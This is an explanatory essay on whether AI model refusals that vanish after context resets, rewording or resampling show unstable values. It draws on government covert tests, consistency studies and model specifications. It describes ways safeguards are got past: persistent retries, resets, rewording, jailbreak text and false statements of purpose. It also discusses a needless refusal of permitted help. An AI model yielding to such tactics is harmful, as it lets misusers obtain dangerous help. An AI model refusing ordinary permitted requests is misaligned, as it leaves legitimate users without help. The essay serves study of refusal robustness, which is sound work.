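# What context resets and rephrasing reveal about the robustness of model refusals

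## How a refusal can disappear, and what is inferred from it

Companies train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to be helpful, but also to refuse some requests. A model that refuses a request sometimes helps when the same person asks again in a new conversation or in different words. A model's disagreement can also disappear. For example, it may insist that a date in a user's essay is wrong, then accept the date when the user starts a new conversation. Many people infer from such reversals that the model never had the objection it gave. Whether they are right depends on what changed between the two attempts and on what a model that did have the objection would have done.

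Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. The model declines because the cabinet might belong to someone else. The user then opens a new conversation and writes that they have lost the key to an old filing cabinet at home and need the tax papers inside, and the model explains how to open it. More than the phrasing changed between the two requests, since the second came in a new conversation. But the refusal can appear to have depended on the phrasing, because nobody retrained the model in between and the steps are the same whoever owns the cabinet.

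### What the model receives

A model generates a response using only what it learned in training and its context: the operator's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the current message. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, in *Context windows*, describes this context as "all the text a language model can reference when generating a response" and compares it to a working memory. Anthropic's *Glossary* contrasts it with the large body of text used in training.

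Anthropic describes the model's input on each turn of a chat as the full conversation history plus the new message, with the model's reply becoming part of the next input. The application resends that history every time. If the model "forgot" something, according to *Messages API & Stop Reasons*, a study guide for developers, the application is at fault for not sending it.

A refusal affects later replies because its text stays in the transcript. When a user argues with it, the model receives the earlier refusal along with the new message. A new conversation doesn't include that record, unless the product has a memory feature that copies notes from old conversations into the new context. Without such a feature, a model that refuses a request and then helps in a new conversation minutes later has not changed its mind in the ordinary sense, because it had no record of the refusal when it wrote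 the second reply.

Parts of the context can also disappear when nobody has reset the conversation. Anthropic notes that chat products can keep a rolling window, in which the oldest turns drop out as new ones arrive. In documentation from the time of its Claude 4.6 models, the company also described removing the model's step-by-step reasoning from earlier turns. The refusal then stays in the transcript without the reasoning that led to it.

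### Why a refusal has a probability

A model does not work out one reply and deliver it. At each step it gives a score to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If token *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

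P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If a reply can begin only with "Sorry", which has a score of 2, or "Sure", which has a score of 0, the model begins with "Sorry" 88% of the time at temperature 1. It does so 98% of the time at 0.5 and 73% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the share approaches 100%, so in practice a setting of 0 means the model always picks the likelier word.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the context and the tokens before it. Add this up over the set *R* of all responses that count as refusals, and the result is a single number for each context *c*:

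p(c) = Σ_{y ∈ R} P(y | c)

That number is the model's probability of refusing. A judge, either a person or a model, decides which responses belong in *R*, and judges differ. A single reply is only one draw. If p is 0.9, two independent draws from the same context will disagree 18% of the time, since 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If p is 0.99, they will disagree about 2% of the time. The owner of the filing cabinet might have got help by resending the first message word for word, in which case the change in phrasing would not be needed to explain the different result. If p stays below 1 by some fixed margin, someone with unlimited attempts will eventually get through. Best-of-n experiments are based on this idea and count a single success in many attempts.

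### Refusals that the model did not write

In a commercial service, a refusal the user sees may not come from the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases. The model may decline in ordinary text, a check on the input may reject the request with an error code, or a classifier (a separate program that screens for policy violations) may cut off the response while it is being sent.

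Resetting and rewording, which is roughly what the user with the filing cabinet did, are routine ways to handle the classifier's interruptions. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the classifier, or to clear the history, because continuing without a reset will bring more refusals. Presumably the offending text is still in the transcript and triggers the classifier again.

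Re-sending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal, according to Anthropic, so these interruptions are mostly not due to chance (the company gives no rate). Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that a developer can usually get a response by retrying on a different Claude model. When one system blocks a request and another answers it, this shows that the two systems differ, but not whether either is consistent with itself. Anyone drawing conclusions about a model's values from a refusal first has to make sure that the model wrote it, which can be hard to tell in a chat window.

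### Five ways of asking again

People speak loosely of "trying again", but there are at least five operations under that name, and they leave different things in place.

| Operation | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Only the random draw | Every word of the context |
| New conversation | The earlier turns go, the refusal among them | The standing instructions, and the request if the user repeats it exactly |
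| Edited turn | One message changes, and everything after it goes | The turns before the edit |
| Compaction | A summary replaces earlier turns | Whatever the summary preserves |
| Rewording | The text of the request | What the user is asking for, if the rewording succeeds |

Compaction, the least familiar of these, can happen when an agent (a model that works through a long task with tools) fills its context window before it finishes. The service condenses the earlier part of the conversation into a summary so the agent can continue. Anthropic calls this the primary strategy for long conversations and agents. If the agent declined a step earlier, the summary may reduce that refusal to half a line or omit it, even if no user tried to undo it.

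The five operations in the table overlap. If the refused request was the first message, repeating it exactly in a new conversation recreates the same context (assuming the same instructions and no memory feature), so the "reset" is just resampling. Regenerating a reply is similar because it deletes the refusal from the transcript and samples again from the context that came before it. At any temperature above 0, all five operations also involve a new random sample. An experimenter who finds that 20% of refusals disappear in a new conversation therefore can't tell how much of that is due to the new conversation without knowing how many disappear under resampling alone.

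The user with the filing cabinet made three of these changes at once by removing the earlier turns, rewording the request and sampling a new response. They also added that the cabinet was their own, and no entry in the table covers adding a fact.

### The covert tests of spring 2026

Why a refusal disappeared matters little when the request concerns a filing cabinet, but some requests are more dangerous. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. All four triggered their safeguards but still gave information that GAO judged sufficient to plan an attack. If persistence can undo refusals that public safety partly relies on, it matters whether the cause is a missing objection, chance variation between responses or a user's successful lie, because each needs a different fix.

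GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which investigators chose the four most-used platforms and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, an explosive device or an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours, although the safeguards responded along the way by denying requests, removing content or suspending accounts. GAO then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

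GAO's published summary credits this result to "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" but does not mention resets or rewording, so it does not support attributing the result to either. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, describes more of the procedure, drawing on the full report. The investigators began with prewritten prompts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. They then improvised follow-ups based on each system's answers. If that account is right, at least part of the work took place inside a growing conversation, which is nearly the opposite of a reset. The failure of the prewritten prompts also counts against the idea that any rewording would have worked.

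The tests also do not show how often a model's refusals fail. Investigators ran the experiment once with each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and one success could come from a model that yields to such an effort nine times in ten or one time in ten. The number of failures also depends on whether responses or whole conversations are counted. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and found three that fell short of its current policy, as Brinsa reports, while GAO looked at what each conversation had produced as a whole and found a viable plan. The companies say they have since strengthened their safeguards.

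*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by "misrepresenting the purpose of a request", but said it could not verify GAO's findings. A false statement of purpose still gives the model new information, and a model that weighs purpose should respond to it. Being open to this kind of deception is a weakness in the safeguard, but it is not obviously a sign that the model's objection was empty.

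### The argument from reversal

One might suspect that a vanished refusal was never serious. The argument for this depends on the idea of a stable value, meaning a lasting disposition to decide by the same considerations whenever they are present, regardless of irrelevant details. In the filing cabinet example, ownership is a consideration and the user's spelling is an irrelevant detail.

1. A stable value gives the same verdict when only irrelevant things change.
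2. Resets and rewordings change only irrelevant things.
3. After a reset or a rewording, the verdict changes.
4. So the refusal did not come from a stable value.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion in the fourth line must find a false premise in the first three. The conclusion rules out only one source for one refusal. It leaves open whether the refusal came from a surface cue (a word or format that sways the decision without bearing on whether it is right) or from something else. It also does not imply that the model has no stable values about anything.

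Premise 1 was made for agents who give one answer. For a system that draws its answers at random, "the same verdict" might mean the same reply every time or the same probability of refusing. On the second reading, the system could refuse once and comply the next time even though its disposition is steady. The section "What a stable value would predict" covers which reading is fair and what else could cause such a flip.

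Premise 2 is already doubtful in the filing cabinet example, because the second message included who owned the cabinet. The section "When a different answer is the right answer" covers rewordings that add information like this. Earlier turns can also carry information, such as something alarming the user said ten messages before, and the section "What earlier turns add and a reset removes" covers how much they affect the decision.

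To test premise 3, experimenters have to count how often verdicts change, separately for each operation. "The same words in a fresh context" covers repetition without rewording, "The same request in other words" covers rewording, and "Thousands of attempts" covers what happens when someone keeps going. "Ways of making refusals consistent" examines how far training can make the premise false.

Even with good counts, the step to line 4 needs care, because it goes from how often refusals reverse to where that behaviour came from. "What a success curve says about a refusal" examines how much can be inferred from the counts about that origin, and "What 'shallow' means inside the network" covers evidence from the model's internal workings.

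## What a stable value would predict

Premise 1 of the argument from reversal is that a stable value produces the same verdict when only irrelevant things change. This premise needs a version that fits a system whose replies are partly random, and the right version depends on what kind of thing a value is.

### Values, rules and habits

A stable value is a disposition, so it concerns what a model would do, even in response to requests that nobody will ever send. Similarly, a wine glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it.

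Take the model that would not explain how to open the filing cabinet because it might belong to someone else. That reply is a single verdict, and quite different dispositions could lie behind it. The model might follow a rule against explaining how to open any lock without its key. It might have a habit of declining whenever "locked" and "without the key" occur together. Or it might value other people's property. To tell these apart, someone has to vary the request. The rule would turn away the owner who has lost the key along with the burglar. The habit would turn away a novelist writing a scene about a locked room, and a burglar could get round it by choosing other words. A model that valued property would help the owner and the novelist, and would refuse the burglar however he phrased his plan. (A burglar who lies about owning the cabinet is a harder case.)

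We should therefore expect a model that holds a value to change some of its verdicts, and consistency alone is a poor test of whether it holds one. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) assumes that consistency is necessary for having a value but doesn't treat it as sufficient for the behaviour people want from a model.

Randomness can come in at this point. Split the context of a request into the considerations that bear on the decision, *h*, and everything else, *s*. A model with a stable value has a probability of refusing that satisfies

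p(h, s) ≈ f(h)

where *f* rises as the case against helping gets stronger. Changing *s* should leave the probability about where it was, and changing *h* should move it in the right direction. A model that refused half of all requests at random would do perfectly well on wording, because its probability never moves, but it would refuse the burglar no more often than the owner.

This seems the fair reading of the premise, because demanding identical replies would deny values to anything with some randomness in it, probably including most people. But it also means that a single switch between refusing and complying can't refute a stable value. Refuting one requires refusal rates measured under more than one kind of change.

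### Four explanations of a flip

If a model refuses a request and later complies with what is meant to be the same one, the change could have at least four causes. These produce different patterns over enough trials.

The decision may depend on a surface cue, such as a polite tone or a word that often appears in harmful requests. If so, the decision changes with the wording, and sending the same text again gets the same answer nearly every time. The cue also has about the same effect on a request for help building a bomb as on one for help opening a cabinet.

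It may have been a borderline judgement, in which the reasons for and against nearly balance. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, describe close choices with a Thurstonian model, in which the value of each option varies a little from one occasion to the next. If option *x* has an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), the probability of choosing it over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

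where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They fitted this to preferences between outcomes, but it can also describe a choice between refusing and helping. Give both options a spread of 1. If refusing is ahead by 3, the model refuses 98% of the time. If refusing is ahead by only 0.2, it refuses 56% of the time, and two attempts will disagree about half the time. The amount of noise is the same in both cases, and only the closeness of the question differs.

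The new request may also contain different information, as when the user adds that the cabinet is in their home and belongs to them. Flips then depend on the relevant facts, however they are worded. Or the model may have no stance and produce an answer only because the situation calls for one. In that case, flips occur in cases that should be obvious as well as in close ones.

| Explanation | Same text again | New wording, same facts | New facts | Where flips gather |
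|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cue | Few flips | Many, when the cue comes or goes | Few, unless the cue changes too | At every level of severity |
| Borderline judgement | Some | Some | Many, since a small fact can tip it | Where the harm is unclear |
| Changed information | Few | Few | Many, in the direction the facts point | Where the facts bear on the harm |
| No stance | Many | Many | Many, in no particular direction | Everywhere |

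Real cases can mix these. Suppose a polite tone reduces refusing's lead in the example above by 0.5. Refusals fall from 98% to 96% where the lead was 3, and from 56% to 42% where it was 0.2. The same cue changes the refusal rate most in borderline cases, so finding that flips cluster there doesn't show that wording had no influence.

A model with no stance can also answer consistently. If it always picks the first option, it will give the same answer every time until the order changes. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models answered surveys, and their answers depended strongly on the order and labelling of the options. Adjusting for this moved the answers toward an even split, so some of the apparent opinions were preferences for a position in the list.

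### The guard who forgets

Imagine an archive guard who must admit nobody without a pass and who forgets every conversation as soon as it ends. He gets 10,000 requests to enter from people without passes and refuses all but one. Does he lack the value that his job calls for?

A guard who really cares about the archive may still open the door to a stranger if he is asked enough times. Suppose a colleague with an ordinary memory has the same chance of yielding as the forgetful guard, 1 in 10,000 per request. If one person asks him every night, 250 nights a year, he hears 7,500 requests over a thirty-year career. His chance of retiring without a single lapse is 47%, since (1 − 1/10,000)^7,500 ≈ 0.47. People would probably forgive him a lapse, and they wouldn't question his commitment if he never had one. The forgetful guard differs from him mostly in the number of requests he has received.

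Resetting the context does make a model's refusals easier to get past. A model that could see a user's thirty-nine failed attempts could become more wary on the fortieth. After a reset, the model has no record of those attempts, but the user has learned from them.

What happened on the night the guard yielded matters most. If the visitor shouted that the building was on fire with someone inside, the guard responded to a new fact, and keeping the door shut would have made him a worse guard. If the visitor said something irrelevant, somebody can repeat it to test him. If the guard opens the door every time he hears that sentence, his chance of yielding to it is close to 1, however good his overall record, and any burglar who learns the sentence can walk in. If he refuses it the next 10,000 times, the lapse was chance. The single lapse isn't enough to tell which is true. Even if all the requests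 were alike and independent, it would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

A long harmful answer that a model gives only rarely may be weaker evidence of bad values than an equally rare harmful act by a person. For some acts, any chance above zero seems damning. If a nurse would poison a patient on one shift in 10,000, for no reason, it would be odd to call her values sound apart from a little noise, because poisoning someone takes planning and a series of deliberate steps and is hard to imagine as a slip. A model's long harmful answer can look just as deliberate, but the model doesn't decide afresh at each word whether to go on. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), once a reply has begun compliantly, the model tends to treat the character it is writing as one that complies, and continues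 accordingly, so one unlucky opening might account for pages of text.

So the guard still has the value, unless visitors can produce the lapse on demand. But even if he has it, the archive isn't safe with him at the door when there are enough visitors.

### How steady people are

The guard's record would be remarkable for a person. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, 72% of participants preferred saving 200 of 600 people for certain to taking a gamble. When the same options were described by how many people would die, only 22% preferred the certain one. It would be strange to conclude that the participants didn't care about lives. Mazeika and colleagues cite this work as a reason to record the preferences of both people and models as probabilities, averaged over different ways of presenting the choice.

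A less charitable comparison is with survey responses. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly on several issues. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that many respondents have no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Such "non-attitudes" don't predict behaviour, don't correlate with related attitudes and don't last. Researchers can check a model for all three, but repeating a question checks only whether the answer lasts. The paper is about the people whose ratings companies use to train models. If some of those ratings reflect non-attitudes, they may cause part of a model's inconsistency, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

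Some philosophers doubt that people have stable characters. Gilbert Harman and John Doris, the best-known defenders of this "situationist" challenge, drew on experiments such as one from 1973, in which most seminary students stopped for a man slumped in a doorway unless they were in a hurry. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that if a model's character is more than superficial role-play, it consists in values and preferences that are stable across situations and over time. A situationist would reply that few humans meet that standard. Doris did allow that people have narrower traits, like honesty in one sort of setting. The equivalent for a model would be a disposition to refuse weapons requests in ordinary chat, which might be reliable there but not carry over to a long programming task.

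### Whose value is in question

The guard is one person throughout, but with a model it is less clear what would have the value. It could be the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the character the weights produce, or only the speaker in a single conversation.

The main source for the view that the value belongs to the conversation is Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who describe a chatbot as a role-player that holds many possible characters open at once. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) take this to undercut the idea of a model as a single entity with fixed opinions. If Shanahan's account is right, a reset may produce a different character, and a model that changes its answer between two conversations is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. The first refusal would then not be insincere, but nothing lasting would have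 stood behind it. Röttger and colleagues don't go that far. Companies now train models toward default positions, and the models Röttger's team tested seemed to fall between a single stable persona and an endless range of characters.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, attribute the value to the trained character. They say a model first learns to simulate many personas from its training text, and later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and values to the Assistant even if it doesn't make sense to attribute them to the underlying network, much as one can discuss what Hamlet wants without thinking the printed play wants anything. On this view, inconsistent answers can result from flaws in how the network portrays the Assistant. For example, a Claude model answered "No" to whether 3 + 5 = 8 and corrected itself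 in the next line. They suggest that the network was combining conflicting expectations about how the Assistant answers. Similarly, they think some strings of gibberish make a model comply with harmful requests by disrupting the network's portrayal of the Assistant.

This explanation is plausible for gibberish, but almost any flip could count as a bad performance of a good character unless there is independent evidence that the performance was bad. The patterns in the table might provide that evidence, since errors in performance should have little to do with the reasons for and against the request.

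Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They describe two extremes. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the "operating system" view, the network only runs the simulation, and every aim belongs to a character. The "router" view lies between them, with the network having a limited mechanism for choosing which character to play.

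Two observations by Marks and colleagues suggest that training affects more than what the model writes as the Assistant. In one test, the user's message said that a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and a harmful one that it tends to avoid, and broke off just before the result. Asked to continue the user's text, the model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The version without the later training showed no such preference across 50 variants. In the other test, the input was the start of a document giving instructions for making a biological weapon, with no user or assistant in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject. Marks and colleagues don't think this evidence settles which view is right, but it does count against the idea that a severe refusal exists only in the conversation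 where it appears.

The trained character is probably the most useful thing to examine when judging refusals. The company tries to shape this character, and users meet it in every new conversation, so a value that belongs to it should persist after a context reset.

### Opinions under rewording

Researchers have mostly used questionnaires to look for stable values in models, and the early results were discouraging. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and no neutral option. Röttger and colleagues gave it to ten models that were current in January 2024. When the prompt didn't instruct the models to choose, five of them never or almost never picked an option, and even the model that chose most often didn't pick one about a quarter of the time. Most of the replies without a choice included a statement that the model couldn't have opinions.

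They then forced the two most compliant models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, to choose an answer, and phrased the opening question in ten slightly different ways. Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view".

The temperature was 0, so chance played little part and the wording must have made most of the difference, which looks like the effect of a surface cue. But the contradictions were concentrated in some of the propositions, as would be expected if the models' judgements on those were borderline. Both models also stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the test under every phrasing, which a model with no stance would not do. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a similar finding by David Rozado,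 that models' political leanings keep the same direction from one test to another.

Moore and colleagues got better results in the same year with more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, translations into four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Their measure is 0 when the spread of answers is identical and about 0.46 when the model reverses itself completely. On the related questions, 84 human participants averaged 0.29 and Meta's Llama 3 averaged 0.19. Llama 3 scored around 0 on women's rights and around 0.4 on euthanasia, and the humans were uneven in the same way.

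Röttger and colleagues had thought models far less stable than people, and the disagreement may be partly due to model size. The favourable finding covers models with at least 34 billion parameters, while Mistral 7B has 7 billion. Borderline judgements would produce the unevenness that Moore and colleagues found, but a controversial topic is one on which people disagree, not necessarily one where the harm is unclear. Their measure also can't distinguish conviction from indifference, because a model that split evenly between yes and no on every question would score 0, the best possible score. That may bear on their odd finding that models without the later training are generally more consistent than the finished chatbots.

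Larger models were still sensitive to format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models of the time 180 survey questions, also at temperature 0. Reversing the order of the answer options, or having the model reply with a number instead of words, often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is the standard deviation between the human populations of different countries on the same questions.

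### Choices between outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues made the strongest case that models have values. They drew up 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and usually sampled each prompt ten times. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. The rankings from GPT-4o and its smaller version also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, renamed the options or put long stretches of unrelated programming text before the questions. A model that had no stance or relied on the wording of the question couldn't have produced these results.

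Some of these preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries well above lives in others. When Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 countries, GPT-4o again favoured some over others when it had to choose, but it chose "no preference" every time that option was available. They conclude that the format largely created the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly, and they consider the pattern of choices better evidence. It is hard to tell from choices alone who is right. But refusing to rank people is also an answer, and arguably the one OpenAI wanted, so a method that forbids it will miss some of what the model would do.

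In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Across 1.2 million choices, the task had a far larger effect than paraphrasing or temperature. The broad order of the outcomes held, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most sensitive to the task when it compared countries. These results make it hard to infer a model's values from one setting. Some of the variation may not be a defect, because a model writing a video script is writing on the user's behalf and might reasonably include views it wouldn't express elsewhere. But that doesn't justify changing how much it values a life.

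If a model holds a stable value, its choices should also respond to changes in what makes an outcome good. Ajayi and colleagues tested this by taking statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and writing seven versions of each, with increasing amounts of what made the outcome good. After checks, they kept 100 of these "ladders" and compared every step with 30 other statements. A model should never choose a statement less often as the outcome it describes improves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of the resulting curves without step-by-step reasoning and in 59% with it. The Mini version did better, at 54% and 74%, and the smallest, Nano, went from 25% to 58%.

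The test is strict in that a single small dip fails a curve, but a flat curve passes, so a model that ignored the improvements altogether would get a perfect score. Even so, the test comes closer to the definition of a value than asking the same question twice. Reasoning helped every version, which suggests that some of the incoherence comes from answering too quickly.

Preferences that come from a real value should also affect what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that fitted rankings predicted 94% of new choices by seven newer models, but it also reports a gap between such rankings and behaviour. In a review of earlier work, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes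 a similar gap between the preferences models state and those their decisions reveal. By Converse's standard, models do well on consistency but less well on acting on their preferences.

### Leaving the conversation

Most of these studies are about opinions and outcomes, which are not very similar to refusals. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) studied something closer to an objection. They gave models a way to end a conversation, which they call bailing, and counted how often the models used it. Depending on the version, the model could call a tool, write a set phrase, or answer an inserted message asking whether it wanted to continue.

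Given real user conversations, three open models left the conversation between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. The higher figures are probably inflated, because about 22% of the departures under the inserted question seemed to be false positives, and the conversations contained replies by other models, which could raise the rate as much as fourfold. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimated the real rate at between 0.06% and 7%.

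Changing the wording within a method mostly made departures more or less frequent, while the kinds of situation that prompted them stayed about the same. A disposition with a movable threshold would behave like that, so the wide range need not mean that there was no preference to measure. But changing the method changed which requests led a model to leave, and the researchers could not explain why. Ensign and colleagues point out that human preferences also shift with the wording of a question, and they don't think this sensitivity makes the models' preferences unimportant.

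They also compared leaving with refusing on 1,630 prompts, most of them requests for harmful things. When they added jailbreaks (text written to get a model past its refusals) to two small Qwen models, refusals fell as expected, but departures tended to rise. In up to 34% of cases, a model would answer the request but leave if given the option, compared with 0–2% without a jailbreak. Someone who saw only the answers would have concluded that the objection was gone. The models may have left because of the jailbreak itself, since jailbreak attempts are among the situations that models tend to leave.

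## When a different answer is the right answer

The owner of the filing cabinet added a relevant fact when they asked again, which contradicts premise 2 of the argument from reversal, that resets and rewordings change only irrelevant things. When judging whether a change is irrelevant, it helps to remember that a model rarely knows who is writing, and that many people could have sent the same message for different reasons.

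A change to a request is relevant if it alters who is likely to be asking and why, or what the reply would let them do. A spelling mistake does neither, so it is irrelevant. Some changes add a claim that would be relevant if true, but that the sender could write just as easily if it were false. "The cabinet is mine" is such a claim, so it is less clearly new information than it first seemed.

### One reply to everyone who might ask

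Anthropic reasons about senders this way in its published constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. The January 2026 version includes what Fortune (2026) describes as hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. For requests that these constraints don't settle, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send the message and ask which reply would be the best policy for all of them. Claude usually can't check who they are, and it will answer many of them. Anthropic adds that some tasks are risky enough to decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the tasks could lead to little harm.

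Simple arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose a share *q* of the senders would misuse the reply. Helping brings an average benefit *b* to each of the others, and each misuser does an amount of damage *d* that they could not have done without the reply. Helping is the better policy when

(1 − q) × b > q × d

or, put as odds, when q / (1 − q) is smaller than b / d.

Suppose 1,000 people ask how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. Of these, 950 are locked out of their own and 50 want to read somebody else's papers. If one snoop does ten times as much damage as one owner gains, helping all of them brings 950 units of benefit and 500 of damage, so the model should help. On these figures, the refusal in the original example was a mistake. Now suppose 1,000 people ask how to open their manager's filing cabinet without leaving marks. Perhaps 700 are snoops, and the rest are novelists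 or careful assistants with permission. The benefit falls to 300 and the damage rises to 7,000, so the model should refuse. The steps for opening the cabinet would be the same in both replies, and the wording changes the right answer only because it changes the mix of people asking.

When the possible damage is extreme, refusing may be right even if nearly everyone asking is honest. If a million people ask a question about a dangerous virus, and the one who would misuse the answer would do ten million times as much damage as each honest person gains, then answering them all does about ten times as much harm as good.

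All these figures are invented, and a model can't look up the real ones. At best, it has learned roughly who tends to write what. It could easily be wrong about the senders, but a model can make that mistake even if its values are good.

### Three pairs of requests

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, contains many pairs of requests that differ in one respect. In one pair, the difference is the user's purpose. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, OpenAI wants the model to calculate it and add a short safety note. If another user asks for help building such a bomb and wants the volume to buy enough explosives, OpenAI wants the model to refuse.

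The change of purpose is relevant, though the arithmetic above doesn't fully explain why. The second message surely comes from a worse mix of people, but the formula for the volume of a sphere is in school textbooks, so *d* is close to zero and refusing doesn't keep the formula from anyone. OpenAI's reason is that helping someone who has indicated an illicit aim would implicitly endorse it. The model should refuse "even if it would have provided the same information in a different context". OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the model distances itself from the bomb but still supplies the formula. If a model can refuse to avoid taking part in a crime, as well as to prevent one, a stated purpose matters even when the information is harmless.

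Context can change the right answer even when it doesn't suggest bad intentions. Asking where to buy rope is ordinary, but if the user has just written that they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, OpenAI wants the model to respond with concern and point to crisis support.

The next pair of requests differs in level of detail. One person asks what methamphetamine is and why it is dangerous, and another asks for the quantities, temperatures and times needed to make it. OpenAI allows a general overview, including the drug's chemical components without their ratios, and forbids the recipe whatever the reason for asking. The level of detail is relevant because it changes what anyone could do with the reply. It is also hard to fake, because someone who wants a recipe but asks for an overview will get only an overview, though they may try to collect the recipe a piece at a time. For this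 reason, some developers have begun to train models to judge the reply they are about to give instead of the request, a method covered in "Ways of making refusals consistent".

Asking for the recipe in another language, in cipher or written backwards doesn't change what is being requested, so a model that refuses in English should refuse these versions too. OpenAI tells its models to treat disguised versions of forbidden content as the same content.

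In the last pair, one person asks for the largest safe dose of a common painkiller, and another asks the same thing but claims, without proof, to be a nurse. The claim shouldn't matter much here, since the dose is printed on the packet and both people should get an answer. It might matter with a more dangerous drug. Anthropic's constitution has a similar example, in which Claude may give more latitude on maximum doses if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while bearing in mind that people sometimes pose as doctors to get past a refusal.

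### OpenAI's rule for unclear intent

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that requests for the same information can deserve different replies, but OpenAI leaves less to the model's judgment. If the user's intent is unclear and nothing else rules out helping, OpenAI tells the model to assume good intentions and comply. The model should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In the bomb example, the model would violate this rule if it answered the plain geometry question by asking whether the user means to build a bomb. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the changes from August 2026 listed in its *Model Release Notes* do not affect this rule.

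A model following Anthropic's suggestion has to estimate benefits and harms across a whole population, which gives it a lot of discretion. In March 2026 OpenAI explained why it is wary of a related kind of discretion. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A fixed rule about stated intent leaves less discretion and makes it easier to predict when a model will change its answer, but it depends on what users choose to reveal.

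### The sender writes the evidence

The main objection to excusing changed answers as responses to new information is that the user supplies that information. A burglar will claim a good purpose if doing so takes no effort and carries no risk. A model that changes its answer because of such a claim, which economists call cheap talk, is relying on very weak evidence.

A user's claim can justify a different answer even though anyone could make it. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to get into a locked gun safe. Of these, 950 own the safe and 50 don't, and helping one intruder does 30 times as much harm as helping one owner does good. Helping everyone would bring 950 units of benefit and 1,500 of harm, so the model should refuse the question when it comes without context. Now suppose 400 of the owners happen to mention that the safe is theirs, while only 5 of the intruders think to lie about it.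 Helping the people who make the claim would bring 400 units of benefit and 150 of harm, so the model should help them and keep refusing the others.

This works only until people learn that the sentence gets an answer. The claim was informative because few people had a reason to make it falsely, and now the intruders have one. All 50 of them will write the sentence, and so will all 950 owners. The figures then return to 950 and 1,500, and the right reply is a refusal again.

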